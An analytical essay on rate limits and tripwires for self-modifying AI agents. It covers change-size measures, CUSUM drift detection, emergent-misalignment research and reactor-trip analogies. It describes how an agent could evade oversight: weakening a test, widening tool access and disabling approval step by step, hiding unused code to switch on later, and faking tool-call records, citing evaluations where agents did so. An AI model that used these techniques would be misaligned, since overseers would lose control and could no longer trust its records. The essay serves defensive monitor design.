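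Tayebati and colleagues ran four models on four sets of tasks (everyday apps, command-line work, and airline and retail customer service), with and without the harness. The gate promoted 1,244 of the proposed rules and retired 1,062. Of the rejections, 383 were based on replay, and in 211 of those (55%) the rule had fixed the failure that prompted it but damaged something that used to work. A gate that checked only whether the original failure was fixed would have let all 211 through. The harness probably missed other rules like these, because each test included at most two protected cases.

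That is good evidence for testing changes against old successes, but much of the system ran without such a test. When replay is impossible, the harness only watches the next three sessions to see whether the failure recurs, and it checks no protected cases. By the paper's counts, replay decided 420 of the promotions, so about two thirds of the accepted rules faced only the weaker test. On the command-line tasks, where replay was never available, the gate retired no rules.

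Performance improved slightly with the harness. The average task score was higher in all 16 comparisons, but only two of the differences were distinguishable from statistical noise. In the largest comparison, the score rose from 0.701 to 0.723. Tayebati and colleagues did not run a version that accepted every rule immediately, so it is unknown how much of the gain comes from the gate. The harness cost 1.72 times as much as the plain agent and took roughly 1.7 to 7 times as long.

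One run shows that changes that are acceptable individually can together make an agent worse. On the app tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna was 0.017 ahead of the plain agent in the first quarter of the run and 0.016 behind it in the last. Over the same period, its average number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. The rules may have contradicted one another, or there may have been too many for the model to use well. A second safeguard, which replays all the saved failure cases under the full set of rules, did not prevent the decline. It detects drops of at least 0.05 on a saved case, but this loss was smaller and spread over many unsaved tasks.

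### Three edits that look harmless one at a time

Gertler and colleagues describe a pattern they call "progressive envelope degradation", in which edits are dangerous only in combination. In their example, an agent first edits a test so that it accepts incomplete output, then gives a new tool write access, and finally disables the approval step that governed that tool. Each edit has an innocent explanation, since tests are often too strict, tools need access to be useful, and approval prompts slow everybody down. But after the third edit, the agent can make changes without asking, and a weaker test checks the result.

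Limits on size would not catch the three edits together, because they might amount to three lines in three files, spread over a month. Gates that measure performance would do little better, because an agent with more access and fewer interruptions will probably score higher, so the second and third edits would look like improvements. Tayebati and colleagues acknowledge that their gate covers only the task performance it measures, and that they assume the agent isn't trying to get around it.

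A kernel blocks the sequence if the test and the permissions are both inside it, but the split between kernel and genome has to be thorough. The Infinity Machine's scoring programs are in the kernel, but the tests for the agent's own tools are in the genome, where the agent may propose changes to them. A builder can add a rule that sends a person every edit that weakens a check or widens access, regardless of its size. The reviewer should see each one alongside all the earlier edits of that kind since the last approved version, because the third edit is alarming only to someone who knows about the first two.

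That comparison needs a trustworthy record. Gertler and colleagues want a log that the agent can add to only through the harness and can never rewrite. For each change, the log would show the old and new values, who requested it, who authorised it, how long it lasted and whether anyone reversed it. The monitor should then compare the log with its own independent observations of the running system. A mismatch could reveal a change that was unauthorised, missing from the log, or made to a part the builder had declared fixed.

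The independent observation matters because agents have already interfered with records of their own actions. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI, agents shared techniques for faking tool calls, so that the command on record differed from the command that ran. Investigators found small-scale faking in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. They also saw attempts to alter earlier entries but did not establish that any succeeded. The same trick could fool a monitor that gets its information about permissions from the agent's transcript. Reading permissions directly from the component that enforces them makes the monitor much harder to fool.

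## Measuring how large a change is

A tripwire must measure how much a system has changed, which a fingerprint can't do. Yudkowsky's counter avoided this by counting every improvement as one, whatever its size. Other measures compare the text, weights or behaviour of two versions, and their results can differ by factors of thousands.

An edit to one line can change a program's behavior more than an edit to every line. An imaginary program of 10,000 lines compares possible solutions to a problem in pairs, scores them and keeps the better one. Changing `return quality` to `return -quality` on one line makes the program prefer the worse solution. Renaming a variable that occurs once on every line from `tmp` to `buf` changes all 10,000 lines, but the program does exactly what it did before.

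### Comparing the text

Counting changed lines is the simplest measure, and every programmer has a tool for it. But the count doesn't measure how much the program's behavior changes. Flipping a minus sign can change what the program does by editing one line, while renaming a variable can edit 10,000 lines without changing what it does. Reformatting a file can also change every line without any effect on behavior.

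Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. A computer finds it by filling in a grid, where D(i, j) is the distance between the first i characters of the old text and the first j characters of the new one:

D(i, j) = min( D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + s )

Here s is 0 if the two characters match and 1 if they don't. The minus sign change has an edit distance of 1. The renaming takes three substitutions on each line, or 30,000 in all. For two files of 400,000 characters, the full grid has 160 billion cells, but tools can skip most of it when the versions are similar. Moving a function takes a deletion and an insertion for every character.

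A distance between syntax trees ignores layout. A parser turns each program into a tree, with operations at the branches, and names and numbers at the leaves. The distance is the smallest number of node insertions, deletions and relabelings that turn one tree into the other. Adding the minus sign inserts one node. The renaming relabels 10,000 leaves, or none if the tool identifies each variable by where the program defines it instead of by its name. With that method, the two edits are ranked correctly, at 1 and 0. But splitting a long function in two can still require hundreds of node edits even though the program's results stay the same, and prompts and memory files have no syntax tree to compare.

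Normalised compression distance works on any kind of file. It uses a compressor, like the one behind zip files, to estimate how much new material one version contains:

NCD(x, y) = ( C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y)) ) / max(C(x), C(y))

C(x) is the length of x after compression, and xy is the two files joined end to end. The result is close to 0 for near-copies and close to 1 for unrelated files. Suppose each version of the program compresses to 80,000 bytes. With the minus sign, the compressor can encode the new version as a copy of the old one with a single exception, which takes perhaps 20 extra bytes, so the distance is 0.00025. The renaming interrupts the copy on every line. At two bytes a line, the distance is 0.25, a thousand times larger. The choice of compressor also matters. Gzip finds repetition only within the previous 32 kilobytes, so on a 400-kilobyte program it can't match the new version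 to the old one, and the distance is close to 1 even if the two files are identical.

### Why text size limits behaviour in neither direction

A better text measure would not solve the problem. Anyone can add a million lines of comments or unused functions to a program without changing what it does. A programmer can also put two complete programs, A and B, in one file, with a line `mode = 0` that selects A. Changing the 0 to a 1 makes the file run B instead. Because A and B can be any programs, two files that differ by one character can have any two behaviours.

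A system could use the same construction to evade a monitor, by adding B as unused code and flipping the switch later. A text measure would detect the addition of B, while a behavioural measure would detect only the flip, so a builder needs both.

The effect of a prompt edit also depends on the model. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) compared models' outputs under the same 20 prompt conditions, on a scale where 0 means identical wording. The average difference was 0.683 for OLMo-2-7B and 0.493 for SmolLM2-1.7B. A limit on prompt edits calibrated for one model may therefore be wrong for its replacement.

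### What Rice's theorem rules out

A monitor could avoid all this if it could read the new version and work out what it will do, but no monitor can do so for every program. Henry Gordon Rice proved this in the early 1950s. His theorem covers properties of what a program does, rather than how its text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide in finite time, for every program, whether it has the property.

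No checker can tell, for every program, whether it ever deletes a certain log file. Given any program P that has no access to the log, one can write a new program that runs P to the end and then deletes the log. The new program deletes the log only if P finishes, so a checker that worked on every program would reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program. A similar argument shows that no general procedure can decide whether two versions of a program behave identically, so no monitor can always tell when a modification has left a system's behavior unchanged.

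The theorem rules out a checker that handles every program, always finishes and is always right. A checker that gives up one of those requirements can still be useful.

Testing on a sample of inputs can't show with certainty how often two versions differ. If a monitor runs both versions on 10,000 random inputs and finds no difference, the builder can be 95% confident that the versions differ on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 inputs of that kind. This bound doesn't apply to other kinds of input, and the test is unlikely to catch a change that someone has designed to take effect on a rare input.

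Proofs are possible for restricted programs. If every loop has a fixed limit and the inputs are of limited size, a checker could in principle try every input. A single pass through a neural network meets these conditions. But 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about 10^4,699 different inputs, so a practical proof has to cover them without trying each one. An agent that writes and runs programs of unlimited length is not restricted in this way.

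The builder can also have the checker label each change "safe", "unsafe" or "undecided", and have the gate reject any change not labeled "safe". This blocks many harmless changes, so some improvements are lost, but it doesn't reduce safety, because no self-modification has to be accepted.

### Comparing what two versions do

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

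KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × log₂( P(x) / Q(x) )

P(x) is the old version's probability of giving output x, Q(x) is the new version's, and the sum covers all possible outputs. The result is in bits, and it is zero only when the two versions give every output the same probability. Suppose the scoring program chooses with some randomness and keeps the better of two solutions 90% of the time. The minus sign lowers that to 10%, so the result is 0.9 × log₂ 9 + 0.1 × log₂(1/9), or about 2.5 bits per choice, compared with 0 for the renaming.

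Nobody can add up the probabilities of every text a language model might write. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, estimate the divergence from a fixed set of 10,000 texts. For each model they list the logarithm of the probability it gives each text, then subtract the averages across texts and across models. If q₁ and q₂ are the resulting lists for two models and N is the number of texts, the divergence is approximately

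KL ≈ ‖q₁ − q₂‖² / 2N

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. They then divide by the average length of a text, which gives a scale in bits per byte.

| Comparison | Typical divergence (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| Same training run, 1,000 steps apart, late in training | 0.01–0.05 |
| Same design trained from different random starts | about 0.1 |
| Before and after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller data set) | 0.40 |
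| Before and after rounding the weights to 8 bits | 0.44 |
| Two random models of the same type | 0.95 |
| Two random models of any type | 2.2 |

Rounding the weights is a routine way to save memory, and the median KL divergence it causes is slightly above the median for fine-tuning. A limit on KL divergence that stopped typical fine-tuning would therefore stop routine rounding too. A monitor might tell them apart by the direction of the change, because rounding shifted related models in nearly the same direction. Within the Llama 2 family, the similarity between shifts averaged 0.98, where 1 means exactly the same direction.

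The main weakness is the fixed set of texts, because an average over them can hide a change that affects very few inputs. A shift of 5 bits per byte on one text in 10,000 adds only 0.0005 to a plain average, a twentieth of the smallest figure in the table. The monitor should therefore record the largest change on any single text as well as the average. KL divergence also doesn't measure whether a change is an improvement, so fixing a fault and introducing one can produce the same value.

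The change in test score, S(new) − S(old), does show whether the system got better or worse at the test. If the test measures how often the program keeps the better solution, the minus sign lowers the score by 0.8 and the renaming leaves it unchanged. But gains and losses can cancel. If a system taking a 1,000-question test corrects 50 wrong answers and gets 50 others wrong that it used to get right, its score stays the same, though a tenth of its results have changed. Counting the answers that switch between right and wrong avoids this problem.

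Test scores also cover only what somebody chose to test. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) followed several models through fine-tuning. In TinyLlama, Gemma and Mistral, the rate of refusing harmful requests stayed near its noise floor of 2–3% while the models' internal representations reorganised substantially. Comparing output probabilities did reveal a change, which is a reason to use a divergence measure alongside test scores.

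### Distance between weights

For a neural network, the direct counterpart of edit distance is the distance between weight vectors. If θ is the list of all the weights before a change and θ′ the list after it, the relative distance is

d = ‖θ′ − θ‖ / ‖θ‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. A computer can work this out from the two files without running the model.

Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, measured this distance for publicly released models. Long stretches of pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text, moved the weights by about 0.37 of their length. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers, moved them by 0.15 to 0.16. Preference tuning, which trains it on pairs of better and worse answers, moved them by only 0.0001 to 0.001. A limit that allowed supervised fine-tuning would therefore also allow preference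 tuning, which moved the weights at most 1/150 as far.

The training stages rank very differently by their effect on behaviour. Shiromani defines the leverage of an update as its effect on the model's outputs, measured in KL divergence, divided by the effect of a random weight change of the same size. On a mixed set of texts, the pretraining stretches had leverages of 0.78 and 0.95, so they affected the outputs no more than random changes would. Supervised fine-tuning had leverages of 5.4 to 5.7, and preference tuning 378 to 22,570. In the small model OLMo-2-1B, preference tuning moved the weights by 0.00085 with a leverage of 1,452. For small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the distance, so a random change would have to be about 38 times as large to have the same effect.

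The signs of the individual changes account for most of this. When Shiromani kept the size of every change in that OLMo update but chose the signs at random, the effect on outputs fell about a thousandfold, while the weight distance stayed exactly the same. Counts of changed lines or edited characters have a similar limitation, since they are the same for a harmless minus sign as for a disastrous one.

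Like renaming, swapping two units inside a network, along with all their connections, moves the weights but leaves the outputs unchanged. Kishino and colleagues suggest that such symmetries help explain why models' weights keep drifting late in training while their outputs settle. For Pythia, a family of models with public training records, the squared weight distance grew roughly in proportion to time, while the divergence in outputs grew roughly as time to the power 0.2. Ten times as many steps therefore gave about ten times the squared weight distance but only about 1.6 times the divergence.

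A monitor could calculate leverage itself, but it would have to run the model on test texts, and the result depends on which texts it uses. Some stretches of pretraining that looked random on prose had leverages of up to 25 on mathematics and code. The method is also approximate and works best for small changes.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The apparent scope of a change can be very misleading. Training a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave on unrelated ones, an effect called emergent misalignment that Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

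Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced this at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They asked each model 44 questions and counted the answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. A model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Models trained on correct answers in the same fields did not become misaligned.

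With the total fixed at 6,000 training examples, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. A small amount of further training could also repair the model. After 35 short training steps on secure code, 0.1% of its answers were still misaligned, and after the same number of steps on correct health advice, 0.5% were.

Very small updates are enough. Wang and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues (2025) produced the effect with a rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix. Such an adapter adds the product of one column of numbers, b, and one row, a, to the original matrix W:

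W′ = W + b × a

For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, training adjusts 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. Those 10,000 numbers can still alter every entry in the matrix, so a count of trained numbers, like a count of characters, puts no limit on the effect.

The effect also occurs in models other than GPT-4o. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites demonstrations in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

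*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict that training a model to misbehave on a narrow task can make it broadly misaligned. It also finds that general misalignment is a more stable and efficient solution for training to reach than misbehaviour confined to the task. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several learning schedules on one model, and none clearly reduced the broad harm while teaching the narrow task equally well. In most of their cases, misalignment grew as the model fitted its training data better. They also trained models on human-written chemistry answers from a public forum. The lowest-rated answers caused more misalignment than the highest-rated ones, but both caused some, so screening the data for obvious faults may not be enough to prevent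 it.

A model's behavior can even change while its weights stay the same. Steering adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered single features in previously aligned models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The weight distance is zero because the only edit is in the software that runs the model.

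Builders can use these results to decide what to put in the fixed test set. If an agent retrains itself to write better code, coding tests won't show whether it has become malicious in other areas. The set needs questions far from the purpose of the change, and the same questions have to be used after every change.

Internal measurements may give earlier warning. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features people can try to interpret. They found a feature, which they called the "toxic persona", that was active in every misaligned model they examined. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. But they already knew which misbehaviour to look for and had test questions that brought it out, whereas a tripwire would also have to detect kinds of misbehaviour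 that nobody has described.

### Limiting learning capacity instead

Another approach limits what a system can become able to learn, regardless of the size of its edits. In *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) measure this capacity by VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that a family of predictors can sort into two groups in every possible way.

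Their example is a learner that separates points on a line using a polynomial, a formula built from powers of x. With powers up to d, the VC dimension is d + 1. Raising d never makes the best fit to the existing data worse, so a learner rewarded for fit, or for flexibility itself, may keep raising it. At d = 999 it can match any labels on 1,000 points, including random ones, so a perfect score is no evidence that it will predict the next point correctly. Under their theorem, a system remains guaranteed to learn from a limited amount of data, whatever the data look like, only if the set of all predictors it could ever reach has a finite VC dimension.

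The rule they derive, called Two-Gate, accepts an edit only if the system stays inside a fixed family of capacity at most K and its error on separate validation data falls by at least 2ε + τ. Here τ is a safety margin that the builder chooses, and ε allows for chance:

ε ≈ √( (K + ln(1/δ)) / n )

where n is the number of validation examples and δ the accepted risk of being misled. Leaving out a constant factor, K = 100, δ = 0.05 and n = 10,000 give ε ≈ 0.10, so an edit must lower the error by 20 percentage points plus the margin. Reducing that to two points takes about a million examples.

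When the conditions hold, every accepted edit lowers the true error by at least τ. This limits the number of accepted edits, which the Infinity Machine's gate does not do. For example, a system that starts with an error of 0.30 and could at best reach 0.10 can make at most ten accepted edits at τ = 0.02.

The validation test would detect the minus sign, but the capacity limit alone would not, because reversing every answer leaves the number of possible groupings unchanged. Two-Gate protects a system's ability to learn, but a system can learn well while pursuing a bad goal.

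The rule is hard to apply to modern systems. The capacity of a large neural network generally grows with its number of weights, so a network with billions of weights would need billions of validation examples before the formula gave a useful result. Wang, Dorchen and Jin acknowledge that such networks often learn far better than worst-case theory predicts. Limiting each version separately is also not enough, because infinitely many families that each contain a single predictor, and so have a VC dimension of zero, can together have an infinite one. An agent that edits its tools, memory and code at once needs a joint limit, and how to calculate one is an open problem. The proofs also assume that the data come from a fixed source, but an agent that picks its own tasks changes its data.

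In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), the same three researchers argue that a self-modifying system should remain correctable. They propose a more practical test, which gives a modified system a fixed batch of corrections and measures how far its behaviour moves. Their evidence is a toy study of a simple classifier. Training it well past a set budget left accuracy almost the same, at 0.915 instead of 0.917, while the gap between its error on new and old data rose from 0.030 to 0.058. The improvement from a fixed correction fell by about 12%. The uncertainty ranges overlap heavily in both comparisons, so the study illustrates the idea more than it establishes it. The researchers accept that keeping a system easy to correct reduces its performance.

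The correction test is still attractive because it measures something a builder needs to know. A monitor could run it on a copy of the system so that the corrections don't alter the working one.

### Choosing among the measures

Text and weight comparisons use little enough compute to be run on every change, and behavioural tests can follow before the change takes effect. Each measure needs its own limit, because adding a line count to a KL divergence gives a meaningless number.

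| Measure | Cost | What it catches | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | Almost none | Bulk rewriting | Reformatting looks huge, and a reversed goal can be one line |
| Edit distance | Low for similar files | Small edits within a line | Moved blocks look like new text |
| Syntax-tree distance | Moderate, with a parser for each language | Changes to code structure, whatever the layout | One node can reverse a program, and prompts have no tree |
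| Normalised compression distance | Low | New material in any kind of file | An unsuitable compressor gives false distances |
| Weight distance | One pass through the weight files | Long training runs | Misses steering and makes preference tuning look tiny |
| KL divergence on fixed texts | Running both versions on thousands of texts | Broad shifts in behaviour, whichever part changed | Rare cases vanish in the average, and routine compression looks like retraining |
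| Change in test scores | Depends on the tests | Gains and losses in known abilities | Gains and losses cancel, and untested behaviour stays hidden |
| Internal features | High, with access to the model's internal activity | Some known tendencies before they affect scores | May miss tendencies nobody has identified |
| Capacity limit | Low for simple learners, with no usable estimate for large networks | Growth in what the system can fit | Misses a reversed goal |
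| Correction test | Retraining a copy | Loss of response to correction | Has only toy evidence so far |

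## Turning size into a rate and setting the limit

Each of these measures gives the size of a change. To turn it into a rate, the builder has to choose a clock.

### Hours, computing steps, versions or reviews

Suppose a system normally makes 100 changes a day, and its builder wants to stop it at about five times that pace. The table shows how many changes the limit would allow under each of four clocks if new hardware made the system ten times as fast, or if the staff were away for two weeks.

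| Clock and limit | Hardware ten times as fast | Staff away for two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Wall time: 500 changes a day | Halt after 12 hours | Up to 7,000 changes pass unread |
| Computing: five times the normal number of changes per unit | No halt at 1,000 changes a day | No limit on the total |
| Versions: a maximum size for each | No halt, with ten times as many versions a day | No limit on the total |
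| Human reviews: 500 changes since the last one | Halt after 12 hours unless somebody reviews | Halt after five days at the normal pace |

People need hours to review changes and decide what to do, so a limit on changes per day helps them keep up in a way that a limit per unit of computing doesn't, because faster hardware increases the changes and the computing together. The number of changes per unit of computing is still worth recording. If changes per day rise while that number stays level, faster hardware explains the rise. If both rise, the system may be getting better at changing itself.

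Of these options, only counting changes since the last review, as Yudkowsky's second counter does, eventually stops a system nobody is watching, even if it changes at its normal pace. This fails if reviewers approve changes without reading them, so a daily limit is worth keeping too. The monitor also has to use a clock that the system can't set, and to add up the changes made by every copy. Otherwise, ten copies each making 400 changes a day would all stay under a limit of 500 while making 4,000 changes in total.

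Some agents from 2026 already slow down their self-modification, mainly to keep their performance stable. The agent in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) does household tasks by day and revises itself at night, keeping an edit only if an extra run on 256 tasks confirms it. It wrote many edits but kept only one. The agent in *PACE* (2026) can edit its prompts often, but can change the structure of its program only once prompt edits stop helping. A change to the main problem-solving function is then checked with a quick comparison on 12 validation samples. With so few samples, harmful changes are easy to miss. A change that breaks one task in ten has a 28% chance of breaking none of 12 tasks picked at random.

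### Why a limit on each step misses drift

If a system increases some quantity, such as the computing it uses per task, by 1% at each of 100 steps, the quantity grows to 1.01^100, or about 2.7 times its original value. A limit of 2% per step would never trigger, and neither would a limit of 15% over any ten steps, because ten steps of 1% add only about 10.5%. A limit of 50% on change from the last reviewed version would trigger at step 41.

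*HarnessX* (2026) reports a real case of this. Its gate rejects any edit that makes the agent fail a task it used to solve. On one benchmark, five edits of the same type passed in a row, each adding a little interference that the gate couldn't detect. The sixth brought a visible regression of 14%, yet no single edit had broken the rule. *Layered Mutability* (2026), an analysis of long-lived self-modifying agents, recommends storing a profile of normal behaviour and raising an alarm when the accumulated difference from it grows too large. *SAHOO* (2026) similarly requires a "Goal Drift Index" to stay below a learned threshold through every cycle of improvement. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found no evidence that establishes how often agents drift when nobody is attacking them, so it is unclear how common the problem is.

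Measuring from the last reviewed version can also miss cumulative growth, because each approval moves the starting point. Three approved increases of 50% each leave the quantity at about 3.4 times its original value. This is another reason to keep an older, fixed version for comparison.

The builder still needs a moving window, because a generous limit on the total could allow one very fast burst. If the count instead resets at midnight, a system can use one day's allowance just before midnight and the next day's just after, and so change by twice the daily limit within minutes.

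Adding up the steps is a poor substitute for measuring the total distance. If a system adds 1,000 lines and then deletes them, the steps add up to 2,000 lines but the distance is zero. With KL divergence, the sum can also be too small. Small divergences grow with the square of the distance, so ten equal steps of 0.001 bits per byte in the same direction take a model about 0.1 bits per byte from where it started, which is ten times the sum of the steps.

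The chance of a serious mistake also builds up. Bukatin (2024), in *Pondering Invariant Properties of Self-Modifying Systems*, points out that if every self-improvement step has the same chance of going drastically wrong, sooner or later one will. At 1% per step, the chance of at least one failure in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. He concludes that as the system improves, the chance per step has to fall fast enough to keep the total low. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) divides one risk budget equally among a fixed number of steps. A budget of 5% over 100 steps leaves 0.05% for each. Doubling the number of steps before the next review halves the risk allowed for each, so every change needs a stricter test.

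### The cumulative-sum test

Statisticians have a standard method for catching small, persistent shifts. E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge published the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, in 1954, and factories use it to notice when a machine is slowly going out of adjustment. It keeps a running total:

S(t) = max( 0, S(t−1) + x(t) − μ − k )

Here x(t) is the latest measurement, μ is the normal level and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The test signals a change when S passes a limit h. Because S never falls below zero, a quiet month doesn't offset a later burst.

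Suppose a system changes by 10 units on a normal day, with a standard deviation (the typical size of the daily variation) of 2. The usual choice for k is half a standard deviation, here 1, and a common choice for h is five standard deviations, here 10. If the average rises to 12 units a day, the total grows by about 1 each day and reaches the limit after roughly ten days. A limit on single days, set at 16 units (three standard deviations above normal), would take 44 days on average to detect the same rise. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) describes a smaller shift, only a fifth of a standard deviation, that a chart checking each sample separately misses.

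The faster detection doesn't cause more false alarms. For charts that detect both rises and falls, SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* gives an average of 370 observations between false alarms with the limit of three standard deviations. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives 465 for a CUSUM with the settings above.

The allowance k makes the test slow to detect small increases, though. At 10.2 units a day, the total rarely builds up, and the test would take roughly 400 days on average to signal. By then the system would have made about 80 units of extra change, so a CUSUM doesn't replace the limit on total distance. The builder also has to hold μ at the value set at the last review, because continually recalculating it from recent data would make a gradual speed-up look normal.

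Self-adjusting limits have the same problem. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) describes a CUSUM for groups of interacting agents whose threshold moves to hold false alarms at a rate the designer chooses. Because such a rule cannot distinguish false alarms from true ones, it could raise the threshold during a long period of real drift until alarms became rare again.

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, ran CUSUM and four other detectors on 100-turn conversations in which language models had to track a changing budget or stock list. Şenol set each detector's threshold using conversations with no scheduled change, to keep false alarms below a set rate. When the models could see the full conversation, accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within twenty turns. None of the quality measures gave a reliable early warning across models. Consistency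 and logical coherence fell far less than accuracy, and stability, the similarity between repeated answers, rose. A single 100-turn conversation contained only enough evidence to detect very large drops. These models weren't modifying themselves, but developers would face the same difficulty with a self-modifying system that makes thousands of edits if they can run only a few dozen full behavioural tests.

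### One false halt every ten days

A tripwire that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm per check and runs 1,000 checks a day will halt the system by mistake once every ten days on average. The chance of getting through a 30-day month without a false halt is about 5%. To reduce false halts to one a year, the chance per check has to fall to 1 in 365,000. There may be fewer halts than this when neighbouring checks use overlapping data, because false alarms then come in clusters and the first one in each cluster stops the system.

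Raising the limit reduces false alarms but causes more misses. In the example of a system that changes by about 10 units a day, suppose a dangerous change would show up as a day averaging 18 units, with the same variation. With one check a day, the choice looks like this:

| Limit (units in a day) | False alarms | Chance of missing the dangerous day |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | About 8 a year | 2% |
| 16 | One every 2 years | 16% |
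| 18 | One every 86 years | 50% |

These figures assume a normal distribution. Software edits probably produce extreme days more often than that, because a routine clean-up can touch every file, so the true false-alarm rates would be higher. The dangerous day is also invented. A builder can estimate false alarms from records of normal operation, but has no comparable records of dangerous self-modification for estimating misses.

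For persistent shifts, making false alarms rarer delays detection much less. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which uses a CUSUM to decide when a model has reasoned for long enough, sets out the standard result. A limit of ln γ is high enough to keep the average gap between false alarms at γ checks or more, and the delay in detecting a real shift is then roughly ln γ divided by the KL divergence between normal and changed data. For a shift of one standard deviation, the delay is about 18 checks when γ is 10,000 and about 23 when γ is 100,000, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about five checks. The result requires independent measurements, which a self-modifying system doesn't supply, since each change can affect the next.

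As with Rice's theorem, no gate that always reaches a decision can avoid both kinds of error in the general case. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that this remains true even if the gate is hidden from the system, but not if each evaluation has a time limit and the number of proposals is finite.

Frequent halts also make people more willing to raise the limit. If a dangerous change occurs once in ten years and a false halt every ten days, the team will have investigated about 365 false halts before the real one. Each will have interrupted work for no benefit, so a slightly higher limit will look reasonable every time the team discusses it. Four increases of 20% double the limit. A builder can slow this down by storing the limit in the kernel and requiring a written reason for each increase, approved by somebody outside the team whose work was interrupted. Preventing false halts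 is better still, for example by letting staff register a planned clean-up in advance.

### How much warning a limit gives

Suppose the rate of change is growing steadily and doubles every d. At time t after it passes the limit, the rate is the limit multiplied by 2^(t/d). Setting this equal to the danger level and solving for t gives the warning time:

warning time = d × log₂(danger level / limit)

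If the limit is 50 times the normal rate and danger starts at 5,000 times, the rate must grow a hundredfold between them, which takes about 6.6 doublings. The warning time is about 6.6 days if the rate doubles every day, and about 66 minutes if it doubles every ten minutes.

The doubling time affects how much warning people get far more than the exact limit does. Raising the limit from 50 to 100 times normal shortens the warning by only one doubling time. If the rate doubles every ten minutes, no sensible limit gives people a working day to respond, because eight hours of warning would require 48 doublings, and the danger level would have to be about 280 trillion times the limit.

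Nobody knows at what rate of change danger begins, so the figure of 5,000 only illustrates the arithmetic. If danger began at 200 times the normal rate, the tripwire would give only two doublings of warning, and if danger began at 20 times, the tripwire would act too late.

The 6.6-day figure also depends on the doubling time staying constant. If the first doubling took a day and each later one took half as long as the one before, the warning would be just under two days, and setting the danger level a million times higher would add only minutes.

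Growth may also come in jumps, without warning. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* shows how a small edit can change an agent's overall behaviour. When the agent opened a reply by restating what "the user" wanted, it ran past the length limit far more often than when it opened by naming the goal. The harness cut off the long reply, and the cut-off end then appeared in the next prompt as the action the agent had taken, which led to more long replies. An edit to how the agent opened its replies therefore affected every later step. That edit was an improvement, but a harmful one could spread through an agent's behaviour in the same way between checks.

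### Reactor trips and stock-exchange halts

Nuclear reactors have long had automatic trips that shut them down when power rises too fast. At one American pressurised-water reactor, the limit is a rise of 6.3% of full power, measured against a reading that lags by about two seconds. A sudden jump of that size trips the reactor, and so does a steady climb of about 3% a second. A slower climb doesn't, so the reactor also has a separate trip on total power, at about 112% of the rated level. A self-modifying system likewise needs both a rate limit and a limit on cumulative change.

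Some reactor designs also trip directly on a short doubling time. For software, this could give an earlier warning than waiting for 50 times the normal rate, but it would be prone to false alarms when edits are few, since going from one edit a day to eight is three doublings. In the Canadian CANDU design, a fixed limit on relative growth is likewise known to cause spurious trips at low power. At higher power, the power level itself is a better guide, and the training page *Figure 37 Power Range Channel* describes a signal that switches off the start-up-rate trip, normally at 10% of full power.

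Reactors reduce false alarms by using several detectors. At another American plant, the rate trip acts at 5% of full power and only when two of four detectors agree. If each detector had an independent false-alarm chance of 1 in 10,000, the chance of two false alarms at once would be about 6 in 100 million. At 1,000 checks a day, a single detector would cause a false halt about every ten days, while the two-of-four rule would cause one about every 45 years. A builder could likewise require separate monitors to agree.

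This works only if the detectors fail independently, but lightning can make several fail at once. *Information Notice No. 85-86* (1985), from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, warned plant operators that lightning was tripping reactors and damaging instruments. The NRC later reported that lightning had affected several plants in the summer of 1985 and in many cases tripped them. *Impact of Lightning Strikes on Nuclear Power Generating Stations* (1999) reviewed events from 1984 to 1998 and found a number of cases of lightning setting off the surge protection on the drives that move the control rods. These records cover several kinds of trips, including some unrelated to growth rates.

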